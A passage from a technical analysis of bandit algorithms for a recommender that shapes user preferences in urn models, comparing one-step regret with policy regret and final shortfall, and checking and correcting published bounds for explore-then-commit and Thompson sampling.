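Nadkarni and colleagues leave the effect of early choices on later users out of regret. For each arriving user, they take the current population and calculate how much the number of type 1 users would rise, on average, if the recommender followed the optimal rule for that user alone. They then subtract the average rise under the recommender's actual policy. The difference is the *one-step regret*, and cumulative regret is the sum of these differences over all T users. The optimal policy therefore starts each step from the population that the learner has produced, including the effects of its earlier mistakes.

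Take the matrix (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) again, for which the rule shows each user their favourite. In the growing urn, a cookery fan who sees the cookery series adds a type 1 ball with probability 0.9, and one who sees the football series does so with probability 0.6. Showing the wrong series to a cookery fan therefore costs 0.3 of a type 1 ball on average. For a football fan the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and the cost is 0.2. In general, these costs are the gaps

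Δ1 = |b11 + b12 − 1| and Δ2 = |b21 + b22 − 1|.

If the recommender shows the wrong arm to a type 1 user with probability e1 and to a type 2 user with probability e2, its one-step regret is

R(t) = z1(t)·e1·Δ1 + (1 − z1(t))·e2·Δ2.

When the recommender picks arms at random, e1 and e2 are both 0.5. If the population is evenly split, each visitor then results in 0.125 fewer type 1 users.

The formula also holds for the fixed urn, where recommending the wrong series raises the chance of losing a cookery fan from 0.1 to 0.4. The published proof for that urn has a plus sign where there should be a minus, but the formula is correct.

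### Comparing two whole histories

The alternative is to compare two services that start with identical urns, one that follows the optimal rule from its first visitor and one that has to learn. The *final shortfall* is how many fewer type 1 users the learner has at the horizon, on average. Dividing it by the number of balls gives the gap in the share of type 1 users.

Theorists who study learning against an opponent have faced the same choice. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) considers a player who picks an action in each round and then suffers a loss set by an "adversary". The adversary need not be hostile, but the losses it sets may depend on everything the player has done so far. Standard regret compares the player's total loss with the losses other actions would have brought in each round, given the history that the player's real actions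 produced. As Arora and colleagues point out, this describes a "peculiar situation" in which the adversary responds to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another.

They propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the player's loss with the loss from playing the other sequence from the start, including how the adversary would have responded to it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also describes policy regret as replaying the episode from the beginning, and standard regret as appending a different action to the current trajectory.

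Standard regret and policy regret can give completely different results. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the player chooses some action y in the first round with probability p. Every later loss is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise, whatever the player does next. Standard regret is zero, because changing the action in any one round would not have reduced that round's loss. But a player who had always chosen some other action would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is about pT. Since every player must start with some action, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adversary.

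A player can also achieve low standard regret without learning anything useful. Suppose one action always makes the adversary assign a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. A player who keeps choosing it loses 1 in almost every round, but regret stops growing because every other action also has a loss of 1 in those rounds. Arora and colleagues say such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

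The urn also changes in response to the recommender's choices. One-step regret has the same structure as standard regret because it evaluates the optimal decision given the learner's own history. The final shortfall is a form of policy regret in which the payoff is the number of type 1 users gained.

Policy regret also depends on the strategy the learner is compared with. Arora and colleagues mostly use a single action repeated forever. That would set too low a standard for the urn, where the best rule may show different arms to the two types. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows the comparison strategy to change over time. This makes no difference in the urn, because no policy, including one that changes over time, beats the optimal rule on average.

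### How an early loss grows or fades

One-step regret and the final shortfall are linked by a short calculation, which is not in the paper but follows from its equations. In the growing urn, a type 1 arrival under the optimal rule adds a type 1 ball with probability 1 − d1*, and a type 2 arrival does so with probability d2*. Write a for the difference between the two:

a = 1 − d1* − d2*.

If the type 1 share is z, the rule adds d2* + az type 1 balls on average with the next user. Now let D(t) be the expected shortfall after t users. Both urns contain N0 + t balls, so the learner's share is lower by D(t)/(N0 + t). Even if the learner treats the next user correctly, it gains a·D(t)/(N0 + t) fewer type 1 balls than the service that followed the rule all along. Any risk of a mistake costs it another R(t). So

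D(t+1) = D(t)·(1 + a/(N0 + t)) + R(t).

With the example's matrix, a is 0.5. A missing cookery fan means that the next visitor is slightly more likely to be a football fan, who is less likely to add another cookery fan. By the horizon, a loss that occurred at user t has grown by a factor of about

((N0 + T)/(N0 + t))^a.

Nadkarni and colleagues compare the two definitions in an appendix and find that one-step regret is larger only if d1* + d2* is at least 1, meaning that under the optimal rule a football fan is at least as likely as a cookery fan to add a type 1 ball. If the sum is below 1, a is positive and one-step regret is smaller.

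The sum is below 1 for all five two-type matrices on which they compare the learning algorithms:

| (b11, b12, b21, b22) | d1* + d2* | a |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The cumulative regret in those comparisons therefore understates how many type 1 users each algorithm ends up missing.

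The opposite can also happen. With the matrix (0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8), the rule shows everybody the cookery series. A football fan adds a type 1 ball with probability 0.7, and a cookery fan with probability 0.6. A learner that has fallen behind has slightly better prospects with its next visitor, so it recovers part of the shortfall.

In the fixed urn the rule changes the number of type 1 users by d2* − (d1* + d2*)z on average, and the same subtraction gives

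D(t+1) = D(t)·(1 − (d1* + d2*)/N0) + R(t).

Here, each new user removes the same fraction of the existing shortfall, so early losses fade exponentially. The final shortfall can't exceed cumulative one-step regret, whatever the reward means are. Nadkarni and colleagues say their appendix comparison also applies to constant influence, but they derive it from the growing urn's expected gain. With the fixed urn's expected gain, one-step regret is always at least as large as the final shortfall, without their condition.

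This difference also matters for policy regret, because long memory makes policy regret hard to control. If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, a method from Arora and colleagues turns an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. It repeats each chosen action for a block of more than m rounds and gives the algorithm the average loss over the block. Only the losses in the first m rounds of a block can depend on actions from earlier blocks, so the average is close to what it would have been if the player had always chosen that action. For a bandit with a fixed number of arms, this gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

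*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves a policy regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for games in which the learner sees only part of what is going on and the opponent has bounded memory. The result extends to opponents who never fully forget but whose memory fades geometrically, as it does in the fixed urn.

In the growing urn, a ball stays forever, so no block would be long enough to remove the effect of earlier choices. Yet this urn is usually less harmful than the worst adversary, because the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of users if a is below 1. The exception is the Pólya urn, where d1* and d2* are both zero and a is 1. If some cookery fans like the football series, the recommender can still miss out on type 1 balls by showing it to them. The shortfall then grows in proportion to the urn, and an early mistake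 leaves a permanent gap in the expected share, much as one bad opening move does in the example from Arora and colleagues.

### A trial of 100 visitors

Suppose the growing urn starts with ten balls, five of each type, and the service expects 1,000 visitors. It runs a trial in which the first 100 visitors get random recommendations, then follows the optimal rule. Assume that the trial always identifies this rule, so that we can measure the trial's effect separately from the risk of choosing the wrong rule afterwards.

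The trial's one-step regret is 12.6 type 1 users. By the end of the trial, the expected type 1 share is 53%, compared with 71% if the service had followed the rule from the start. The urn then has 110 balls, so the shortfall is already 19.3 users. The shortfall exceeds 12.6 because the first losses grew during the trial.

The service makes no mistakes with the other 900 visitors, so its cumulative regret stays at 12.6, but its shortfall triples to 58.5 users. The final share is 71.2% rather than 77.0%. More than three quarters of the missing users therefore result from the changed population, and one-step regret does not count them.

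Early losses grow much larger by the horizon than late ones. Losing one type 1 ball with the first visitor leaves a shortfall of 9.7 balls at the horizon, compared with 3 for a ball lost with the 100th visitor and barely more than 1 for a ball lost with the 900th.

Suppose a service already knows the rule but must give 100 visitors random recommendations, perhaps to audit its estimates, and can choose when. The next table compares randomizing for the first 100 visitors with randomizing for the last 100. It also includes a fixed urn of 1,000 balls, about the size the growing urn reaches. Both urns start evenly split.

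| Urn and timing of random recommendations | One-step regret | Final shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Growing, first 100 visitors | 12.6 | 58.5 |
| Growing, last 100 visitors | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| Fixed, first 100 visitors | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| Fixed, last 100 visitors | 13.0 | 12.7 |

In the growing urn, one-step regret slightly favours running the audit early, although doing so loses about four times as many type 1 users by the horizon. A mistake with a cookery fan adds 0.3 to regret, while a mistake with a football fan adds 0.2. There are fewer cookery fans at the start, so random recommendations add less regret per visitor then. In general, if Δ1 is larger than Δ2, a service that has fallen behind incurs less regret from its next mistake because it has fewer type 1 users to lose. This is a mild version of the problem that Arora and colleagues identified, in which a player can reduce regret by making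 the alternatives worse.

In the fixed urn, early is the better time by either measure, because the population has 900 visitors in which to recover.

### Small regret and a growing shortfall

The logarithmic bounds that Nadkarni and colleagues give for both learning algorithms are bounds on one-step regret. In the growing urn, they do not imply that the final shortfall is logarithmic. The first trial shows why if the horizon is longer:

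| Visitors | One-step regret | Final shortfall | Gap in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.6 | 19 | 17.5 points |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 59 | 5.8 points |
| 10,000 | 12.6 | 184 | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | 12.6 | 582 | 0.6 points |

The regret does not grow after the trial, but the shortfall keeps growing in proportion to √T because a is 0.5. The urn grows faster than the shortfall, so the gap in share shrinks towards zero.

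The same thing happens if the learner goes on making mistakes at a falling rate. Suppose its one-step regret with user t is about c/t for some constant c, which adds up to a logarithmic total. Each of those losses grows by a factor of about (T/t)^a, so the final shortfall is roughly

c·T^a·(1/1^(1+a) + 1/2^(1+a) + 1/3^(1+a) + …).

If a is positive, the early terms dominate the sum in brackets, which stays finite however many terms it has, so the shortfall grows like T^a. If a is zero, the shortfall grows logarithmically, as the regret does. If a is negative, the shortfall stays bounded. In the fixed urn, a learner whose one-step regret falls like c/t has a shortfall that shrinks to zero.

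No learner that starts without information can avoid this growth when a is positive. Both explore-then-commit and Thompson sampling choose the first arm at random, so in the example they lose 0.125 of a type 1 user with the first visitor, and that loss alone grows like T^a. In the growing urn, the better of two good learners is therefore the one with the smaller multiplier of T^a, since their growth rates are the same. The multiplier depends mostly on how many mistakes the learner makes while the urn is small.

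Whether a growing shortfall matters depends on what the advertiser wants. Nadkarni and colleagues state the goal as a share of the population. On that measure, a learner with logarithmic one-step regret eventually catches up, except in the Pólya case. An advertiser who earns money from each cookery fan would care about the 582 missing customers, even in an audience of 100,000.

### The case for the one-step measure

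Nadkarni and colleagues argue that two policies can be meaningfully compared only if they act on the same population. Otherwise, a comparison in week ten would mix the quality of that week's decisions with the effects of everything before it. A recommender that started badly but has since learned the rule has zero one-step regret, because its decisions are now perfect. One-step regret is therefore the right measure of whether a system has learned.

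One-step regret is also convenient for proofs. It is a gap multiplied by the probability of a mistake, summed over the two types, so methods from the ordinary bandit problem carry over with few changes. If one-step regret is zero at every step, the final shortfall is also zero under both recursions.

Even if policy A does better than policy B at every step from the same state, A can still have higher regret at some steps, because in a real run each policy acts on the population it has created. Their argument that A will always have lower regret holds if both policies face the same population at each step. Suppose A follows the optimal rule for the first 100 visitors in the example and then shows the wrong series 49.9% of the time, while B shows the wrong series 50% of the time throughout. A is better on any given population, but at visitor 101 its one-step regret is 0.135 and B's is 0.127,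 because A has more cookery fans to lose.

A more serious objection is that the recommender is meant to change the population, and a measure that resets the comparison after each user omits much of that change. For the growing urn, one-step regret is best read as a count of direct losses, and the recursion is needed to convert them into missing users at the horizon. For the fixed urn, the count is too high because it still includes early losses from which the population has recovered.

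Nadkarni and colleagues plot the type 1 share over time next to each algorithm's cumulative regret. The gap between the optimal share curve and a learner's share curve at the last step, multiplied by the number of balls, gives the final shortfall.

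## How much regret does explore-then-commit incur?

Measured by one-step regret, explore-then-commit loses type 1 users in two ways. It shows about half of the trial's visitors the wrong arm, and afterwards it may commit to the wrong policy. Nadkarni and colleagues use the same algorithm for both urns:

1. For each of the first m visitors, the recommender notes the visitor's type, picks an arm at random and records whether the visitor likes it.
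2. It estimates each of the four reward means as the share of showings that earned a like.
3. It applies the optimal rule to the estimates, committing each type to arm 1 if that type's two estimates add up to more than 1 and to arm 2 if they add up to less.
4. It keeps to these choices for the remaining T − m visitors, whatever their reactions.

Here m counts all the visitors in the trial, not the showings of each arm. The published pseudocode starts every count of showings at 1 instead of 0, so it slightly underestimates every mean.

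The recommender can commit to the right arm for one type and the wrong arm for the other. Write p_err and q_err for the probabilities of a wrong commitment for type 1 and type 2. The two parts of the regret are then

trial: the sum of ½·[z1(t)Δ1 + (1 − z1(t))Δ2] over the first m visitors,

commitment: the sum of z1(t)·p_err·Δ1 + (1 − z1(t))·q_err·Δ2 over the rest.

### A bound for symmetric populations

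Nadkarni and colleagues could not bound this total for every matrix, but they give a theorem for the symmetric case, in which b11 = b22 and b12 = b21. Both types then have the same gap, so the population's make-up drops out of the formula, and the rule shows everybody the same arm. The regret is at most

mΔ1/2 + (T − m)Δ1·e^(−mΔ1²/8).

If m is 8 log T/Δ1², this comes to about (4/Δ1) log T.

One of the paper's examples is the matrix (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9), where all visitors like their favourite series with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7. The gap is 0.6, and the rule shows everybody the cookery series. With 1,000 visitors, the formula sets a trial of about 154 visitors. The trial adds 46.2 type 1 users to the regret, and the possibility of a wrong commitment adds at most 0.5. Recommending at random to all 1,000 would give a regret of 300.

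That trial is longer than necessary. A trial of 98 visitors minimizes the same bound, at 36. The true regret is smaller still. If each combination of type and arm gets exactly a quarter of the trial's visitors, and a coin toss settles ties, the regret calculated from the exact probabilities is lowest, at about 11, with a trial of about 30 visitors.

For smaller gaps, the recommended trial can be longer than the whole horizon. With a gap of 0.2, it would last 1,382 visitors, but the horizon is only 1,000. Both types have this gap in the matrices (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6). The theorem doesn't cover these matrices because they aren't symmetric, but a symmetric matrix with the same gap would have the same problem. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains why small gaps lead to more regret. A smaller gap Δ proportionally reduces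 the regret from each mistake, but the number of showings needed to tell the arms apart grows like 1/Δ², so total regret grows like 1/Δ.

### Checking the proof

The proof assumes that each arm gets m/2 reactions from type 1 users. The trial shows each arm to about m/2 visitors, but some are type 2, and their reactions carry no information about b11 or b12. In an evenly split population, each estimate uses only about m/4 reactions.

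A second slip works in the opposite direction. Nadkarni and colleagues note that a reward of 0 or 1 is ½-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its average strays from the true mean no more than a normal variable with standard deviation ½ would allow. They then calculate as if the figure were 1. With the correct figure, and with a fraction s of the trial's visitors being of type 1 and split equally between the arms, the probability of a wrong commitment for type 1 is at most

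e^(−smΔ1²/2).

This is no larger than the published e^(−mΔ1²/8) as long as s is at least a quarter, and the same holds for type 2. In an evenly split population it is much smaller, and a trial half as long would give the published guarantee.

In a symmetric population, d1 equals d2 during the trial, so the type 1 share drifts towards one half and only a lopsided start can violate the condition. If 1% of users are of type 1 and the urn is so large that the trial hardly changes it, there is a 21% chance that none of the 154 trial visitors is of type 1. The estimates for type 1 would then stay at zero, and the recommender would wrongly commit to the football series for cookery fans. Under the published formula, the chance of that mistake is below 0.1%.

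The number of visitors in each combination of type and arm also varies by chance. The published bound on the probability of a wrong commitment holds if each of the four combinations gets at least m/8 visitors, which is 20 in the example. The average is 38 or 39. If the population stays evenly split, the chance that any combination gets fewer than 20 is about 3 in 10,000.

Two smaller problems don't affect the order of the regret. First, the proof multiplies the probability of a wrong commitment by the average share of each type, although a wrong commitment changes those shares. Allowing for this at most doubles the second term. Second, the remainder after (4/Δ1) log T is of constant order, not of order 1/T as printed, because at the recommended m the second term equals Δ1(T − m)/T, which approaches Δ1 as T grows.

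### A separate trial for each type

The general matrix is easier to handle if the recommender runs a separate trial for each type. An update is *favourable* if it raises the number of type 1 users or, when a type 1 user arrives in the fixed urn, leaves that number unchanged. For a type 1 user, arm 1 leads to a favourable update with probability b11 and arm 2 with probability 1 − b12. Choosing an arm for type 1 users is therefore an ordinary two-armed bandit problem, in which favourable updates are the rewards and the gap is Δ1. For type 2 users, these probabilities are b21 and 1 − b22, and the gap is Δ2. All four reward means are constant, so the changing population affects only how often the recommender faces each problem.

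The ordinary bound for explore-then-commit now applies to each type. If the recommender alternates the arms for type i until it has shown each one n_i times, the regret from that type is at most

n_iΔ_i + TΔ_i·e^(−n_iΔ_i²).

Setting n_i to log T/Δ_i² for each type gives a total of at most

(1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2) log T + Δ1 + Δ2.

This calculation is not in the paper. It holds in both urns and for every matrix without a zero gap. A type with a zero gap adds no regret because either arm is right. For the symmetric example with 1,000 visitors, the bound is 24 type 1 users instead of 46. For the matrix (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6), the recommender would show each series to 77 cookery fans and 173 football fans, and the bound is 58. Recommending at random throughout would incur a regret of about 127.

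If one type stops arriving before its trial ends, it also stops adding regret, so the bound still holds. A single trial that continued for everybody until both types had met their quotas would need both types to keep arriving. While the recommender waited for the rarer type, it would keep making random recommendations to the more common one. With separate trials, it can commit for football fans in the first week and still be testing on cookery fans in the third.

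### Setting the length without knowing the gap

These trial lengths depend on the horizon and on the gaps. An unknown horizon is easier to handle than unknown gaps. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) points to a standard remedy, the *doubling trick*, in which the algorithm starts with a guessed horizon and doubles it each time it runs out. The recommender can keep its earlier data because the reward means do not change. Doubling T adds only 0.69/Δ² to the required number of showings of each arm to each type, or about two showings when the gap is 0.6.

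Not knowing the gap is a bigger problem, because a trial length based only on the horizon leaves regret far above log T when the horizon is long. For two arms and 1,000 visitors, the trial length that *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) recommends is about 120 showings of each arm.

Garivier and colleagues worked out exactly how much of this cost is unavoidable in the ordinary problem. They considered two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. In each case the lowest achievable regret is a multiple of log T/Δ for large T, and the table gives the multiplier:

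| | Fixed trial length | Trial that stops when the data allow | No separate trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | none works | 4 | 2 |

The right trial length is about 4 log T/Δ² showings per arm. It depends on the gap Δ, so no fixed length works when the gap is unknown. If a trial is shorter than this by a fraction ε, regret grows at least as fast as T^ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. A length that is safe for every gap would have to grow faster than log T, and so would the regret.

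For a known gap, an adaptive trial can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test alternates the arms and stops once the evidence favors one of them by a set margin. On average it needs a quarter as many observations as a fixed trial with the same error rate, which accounts for the drop from 4 to 1. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* traces the factor of four to two measures of how easily data can separate two hypotheses. Relative entropy limits how short an adaptive trial can be on average, while the length of a fixed trial depends on the Bhattacharyya divergence, which is a quarter as large here. The adaptive trial is shorter on average because it can end early in typical runs, whereas a fixed trial must always be long enough for unlucky ones.

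If the gap is unknown, the recommender can end the trial once the difference between the two average rewards after t visitors reaches √(8 log(T/t)/t). This threshold falls as the trial goes on, so smaller gaps get longer trials. For shaping, the recommender would run the rule separately for each type and compare the rates of favourable updates. Outcomes of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most ½, so the recommender could halve the threshold. With 1,000 visitors and a gap of 0.6, a typical trial would then end after about 11 showings of each arm.

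The lower variance also divides the multipliers in the table by at least four. The multiplier for a fixed trial with a known gap becomes 1 for each type, the same as in the separate-trial bound above.

Even the best adaptive trial has twice the regret of a method that never separates exploration from exploitation. Garivier and colleagues attribute this to having to commit. If the arm that looked better at first later gives disappointing rewards, a fully sequential method can go back to the other arm, but explore-then-commit cannot.

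This ranking applies to long horizons. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, Garivier and colleagues found that the adaptive trial for unknown gaps did very well at short horizons. Other methods beat it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, and until then even knowing the gap did not help them in this setting.

The limits can also overstate regret. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* gives an exact formula for the regret of fixed trials with normal rewards. With a gap of 0.6 and a horizon of 1,000, the best trial shows each arm 30 times and incurs a regret of about 24, while 4 log T/Δ is 46. The paper also tested fully sequential algorithms on film ratings, counting four or more stars as a like. After 20,000 rounds, the regret of the asymptotically optimal algorithms was between 53% and 81% of the theoretical limit.

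### Going back to the rejected arm

A second trial can remove the factor of two. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, proved this with an algorithm that has four stages:

1. A short trial compares both arms.
2. The recommender shows the apparent winner many times, which gives a precise estimate of its mean.
3. It returns to the rejected arm and shows only that arm until it can tell the two means apart.
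4. It commits to the better arm for good.

In an ordinary trial, both averages are uncertain, but by the third stage here, almost all the uncertainty comes from the rejected arm, so the recommender needs fewer showings to settle the comparison. The regret multipliers are 2 for an unknown gap and ½ for a known one, as in the last column of the table. Jin and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need to know the horizon. Another version reads its results in a few batches, and the expected number of batches does not grow with T. The batched version would suit a service that collects reactions overnight instead of after each visitor.

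The order of the stages could help in the growing urn. In the version for a known gap, the length of the first trial grows only like log log T, and most of the exploration comes in the third stage, after the recommender has been showing each type its probable best arm for some time. Nobody appears to have analysed the algorithm for preference shaping, but each type's choice is an ordinary bandit problem, so the bounds on one-step regret should still apply.

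*Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (Jiang, Tang and Zhang, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about fixed trials in a different problem. A firm can experiment for N rounds and must then commit to one option for the remaining T − N rounds, when the rewards will be different. One of the paper's examples is a web platform testing designs before a privacy law takes effect. The platform knows how the law will change the rewards, but the best design under the old rules may not be the best under the new ones.

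Jiang and colleagues' algorithm reserves part of the experiment for finding the option that will be best after the change and uses the rest to earn as much as possible in the meantime. If both phases are long, its regret with K options is of order K^(1/3)(T − N)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm has a better worst-case rate, even if it adjusts the size of the reserve as data come in. This is consistent with Garivier and colleagues' results, because the rate is for the least favourable gaps and ignores constant multipliers, while the table compares multipliers for a given gap.

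### A shorter trial for the final population

These trial lengths are all chosen to keep one-step regret low. An advertiser who cares about the number of type 1 users at the horizon should choose a different length, because early losses in the growing urn can increase by then, depending on a = 1 − d1* − d2*.

Suppose a is positive and the probability of a wrong commitment is at most e^(−cm). Losses in a short trial come early, so they grow roughly in proportion to (T/m)^a. Losses from a wrong commitment are spread over the whole horizon and grow on average only by the constant factor 1/(1 − a). The trial's losses therefore increase relative to those from the wrong commitment it is meant to prevent.

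To minimise regret, the recommender should stop the trial when e^(cm) is roughly proportional to T, which makes m about (log T)/c visitors. To minimise the shortfall, it should stop when e^(cm) is roughly proportional to T^(1−a)·m^a, which for large T makes m about (1 − a)(log T)/c. Since 1 − a equals d1* + d2*, the ratio of the second trial length to the first approaches d1* + d2* as T grows. The trial that minimises the shortfall is therefore shorter if this sum is below 1. If the sum is above 1, early losses fade and that trial is longer.

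Take the symmetric matrix (0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9), for which the gap is 0.3 and d1* + d2* is 0.5. The urn starts with five balls of each type and the service expects 100,000 visitors. The table uses the corrected bound for an evenly split population, e^(−mΔ1²/4), and compares the best trial by each measure:

| Trial length | Bound on one-step regret | Approximate bound on final shortfall |
|---|---|---|
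| 374 visitors | 63 | 1,570 |
| 274 visitors | 104 | 1,420 |

The shorter trial has a higher regret bound because it is more likely to end in a wrong commitment, but its bound on missing type 1 users is lower. It is only 27% shorter than the other trial because the m^a term matters even at this horizon. The full 50% reduction appears only for much larger T.

In a fixed urn, the effect of early losses fades, so the best trial for the final population is longer than the best trial for one-step regret. For the same matrix, with 100 balls and 1,000 visitors, minimising the bound on one-step regret gives a trial of about 160 visitors, and minimising the bound on the shortfall gives about 260.

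## How much regret does Thompson sampling incur, and does the published proof hold?

Thompson sampling avoids having to choose a trial length. Nadkarni and colleagues give each of the four reward means its own Beta distribution, starting from Beta(1, 1). For each visitor, the recommender then does the following:

1. It notes the visitor's type.
2. It draws one random value for each reward mean from that mean's current distribution.
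3. It adds up the two draws for the visitor's type and shows arm 1 if the sum is above 1, or arm 2 if it is below.
4. If the visitor likes the arm, it adds 1 to the α of the distribution for that type and arm. If not, it adds 1 to the β.

Suppose the first visitor is a cookery fan, and the recommender draws 0.35 for the fan's chance of liking the cookery series and 0.48 for the football series. The sum is 0.83, which is below 1, so it shows the football series, and the fan likes it. That reaction works against type 1, but it also makes the recommender less likely to repeat the mistake. The distribution for cookery fans and the football series becomes Beta(2, 1), which favours high values. The sum is then more likely to exceed 1, and the next cookery fan will see the cookery series with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

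Suppose the draws for that second fan are 0.55 and 0.80. The sum is 1.35, so the fan sees the cookery series and likes it. Both distributions for cookery fans are now Beta(2, 1), and the third cookery fan will see the cookery series with probability 5/6. A football fan arriving now would still be equally likely to see either series, because the recommender has learned nothing about football fans.

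Under Thompson sampling with the symmetric matrix (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9), the first three cookery fans see the wrong series with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32, averaged over all possible draws and reactions. In an explore-then-commit trial, the probability would be 0.5 for all three. The improvement comes early, when mistakes in the growing urn do the most harm.

### The published bound

Nadkarni and colleagues state that the cumulative one-step regret of this algorithm is at most

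((z\*)²/4) · [1/(f1(1 − f1)Δ1) + 1/(f2(1 − f2)Δ2)] · log T,

where z\* is the long-run type 1 share under the optimal rule. The theorem describes f1 and f2 only as constants below 1 that depend on the parameters of the algorithm. According to the proof, f1 is the fraction of type 1 users who see arm 1, and f2 is the fraction of type 2 users who see arm 2. Each is therefore the fraction of a type who see their own favourite.

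A cookery fan sees the wrong series only if the two draws add up to a number on the wrong side of 1, in which case their sum differs from b11 + b12 by at least Δ1. The proof bounds the probability of such a large error using Chebyshev's inequality. By this inequality, the probability that a random quantity lands further than a given distance from its mean is at most its variance divided by the square of that distance.

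After n reactions, the variance of a Beta distribution is at most 1/(4(n + 3)). Nadkarni and colleagues take arm 1 to have been shown about f1·t times after t visitors, and arm 2 about (1 − f1)·t times. Both counts grow in proportion to t, so the bound on the probability of a mistake falls like 1/t. Summing 1/t over all T visitors gives log T.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof needs f1 and f2 to stay strictly between 0 and 1, but then the algorithm never stops making mistakes. In the symmetric example, the rule shows everybody the cookery series. If f1 is 0.9 and f2 is 0.1, one in ten visitors of each type sees the football series instead. Each of these mistakes loses 0.6 of a type 1 user. The regret is therefore 60 after 1,000 visitors, where the published bound is 49, and 6,000 after 100,000 visitors, where the bound is 82.

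If the algorithm does learn, f1 approaches 1 and f2 approaches 0, and the bound divides by numbers that approach zero. For example, if a growing urn starts with 100 balls, evenly split, roughly 760 of the first 1,000 visitors would be cookery fans and 240 football fans. If the recommender made only seven mistakes with each type, the bound would be about 320, higher than the regret of 300 from recommending at random throughout.

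Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, worked out what fraction of showings each arm receives when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The number of times the algorithm shows a worse arm settles close to 2σ² log T/Δ², so that arm's share of all showings tends to zero. The split between two arms converges to a random value only when they are exactly equally good. In preference shaping, the gap between such arms is zero, so any split is harmless, but the published bound is infinite because it divides by the gap.

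Letting the fractions change over time doesn't save the argument. Suppose that after t visitors, the recommender has shown cookery fans the wrong series c·log t times, for some constant c. That is a realistic number for an algorithm with logarithmic regret. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability of another mistake by about

1/(4cΔ1² log t),

and the sum of these terms over T visitors is of order T/log T, which is barely better than linear. With seven wrong showings by the 1,000th visitor, the inequality allows a 7% chance of a mistake with a cookery fan. In an algorithm whose regret is logarithmic, it would be about 0.1%.

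Chebyshev's inequality is too weak here because it uses only the variance, which falls as 1/n, while the probability that a draw lands far from the centre of the distribution falls exponentially with n. Showing the wrong arm a few times is therefore enough to make further mistakes very rare, so an algorithm can have logarithmic regret while hardly ever testing that arm.

Two other errors affect only the constants. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to the distance between a draw and the true reward means, but the inequality bounds the distance between a draw and the mean of its own distribution. The proof therefore omits a term for the error in the estimates, which would roughly double the bound if sample sizes were fixed. The proof also treats all t visitors as cookery fans when it multiplies the numbers of showings together. Correcting this removes the factor (z\*)², which raises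 the bound by about 30% in the symmetric example.

Nadkarni and colleagues extend the theorem to the fixed urn on the grounds that one-step regret has the same formula there. The extension therefore has the same problems.

### The same algorithm on two ordinary bandits

The theorem's conclusion is still right. The proof can start from the same two ordinary bandits as for explore-then-commit, with favourable updates as rewards. The arms have means b11 and 1 − b12 for cookery fans, and b21 and 1 − b22 for football fans. The remaining step is to check that the algorithm behaves like standard Thompson sampling on each bandit.

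For a cookery fan, the recommender shows arm 1 if the draws for b11 and b12 add up to more than 1, or equivalently, if the draw for b11 is higher than 1 minus the draw for b12. When a quantity follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, 1 minus that quantity follows Beta(β, α). The recommender therefore draws one value for each arm's chance of a favourable update and shows the arm with the higher value, as standard Thompson sampling does.

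The updates match too. If a cookery fan dislikes the football series, the recommender adds 1 to β. β comes first in the swapped distribution, so a dislike counts as a success and a like as a failure. The starting distribution, Beta(1, 1), is the same after swapping. The same argument applies to football fans, and the draws for the type that has not arrived go unused. All of this is exact, and it holds in both urns because the probabilities of a favourable update are the same in both. The argument is not in the paper but follows from its equations.

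The number of cookery fans among the first T visitors is random and depends on how earlier visitors reacted. We can handle this by picturing two queues, one of cookery fans and one of football fans, in which each person's reaction to each series is fixed in advance but unknown to the recommender. The urn determines only which queue moves next. What the 50th cookery fan sees depends on the reactions of the first 49 and on the recommender's random draws, regardless of how many football fans came in between. At most T people can leave either queue by the horizon, and the number of mistakes never falls as a queue moves. The expected number of mistakes with cookery fans is therefore no higher than standard Thompson sampling would make with T of them. Multiplying that bound by Δ1 and adding the equivalent for football fans gives a bound on cumulative one-step regret.

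This repair works only if the recommender can see types, because otherwise it would not know which bandit a reaction belonged to. The reward means must also stay fixed, or the two bandits would no longer be ordinary ones. The population may change in any way, including ways that neither urn describes.

### How many mistakes are unavoidable?

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, analysed exactly this algorithm, with rewards of 0 or 1 and flat starting distributions. For two arms and any positive ε, they proved that its regret is at most

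(1 + ε) · Δ · (log T + log log T)/K(p, q) + C,

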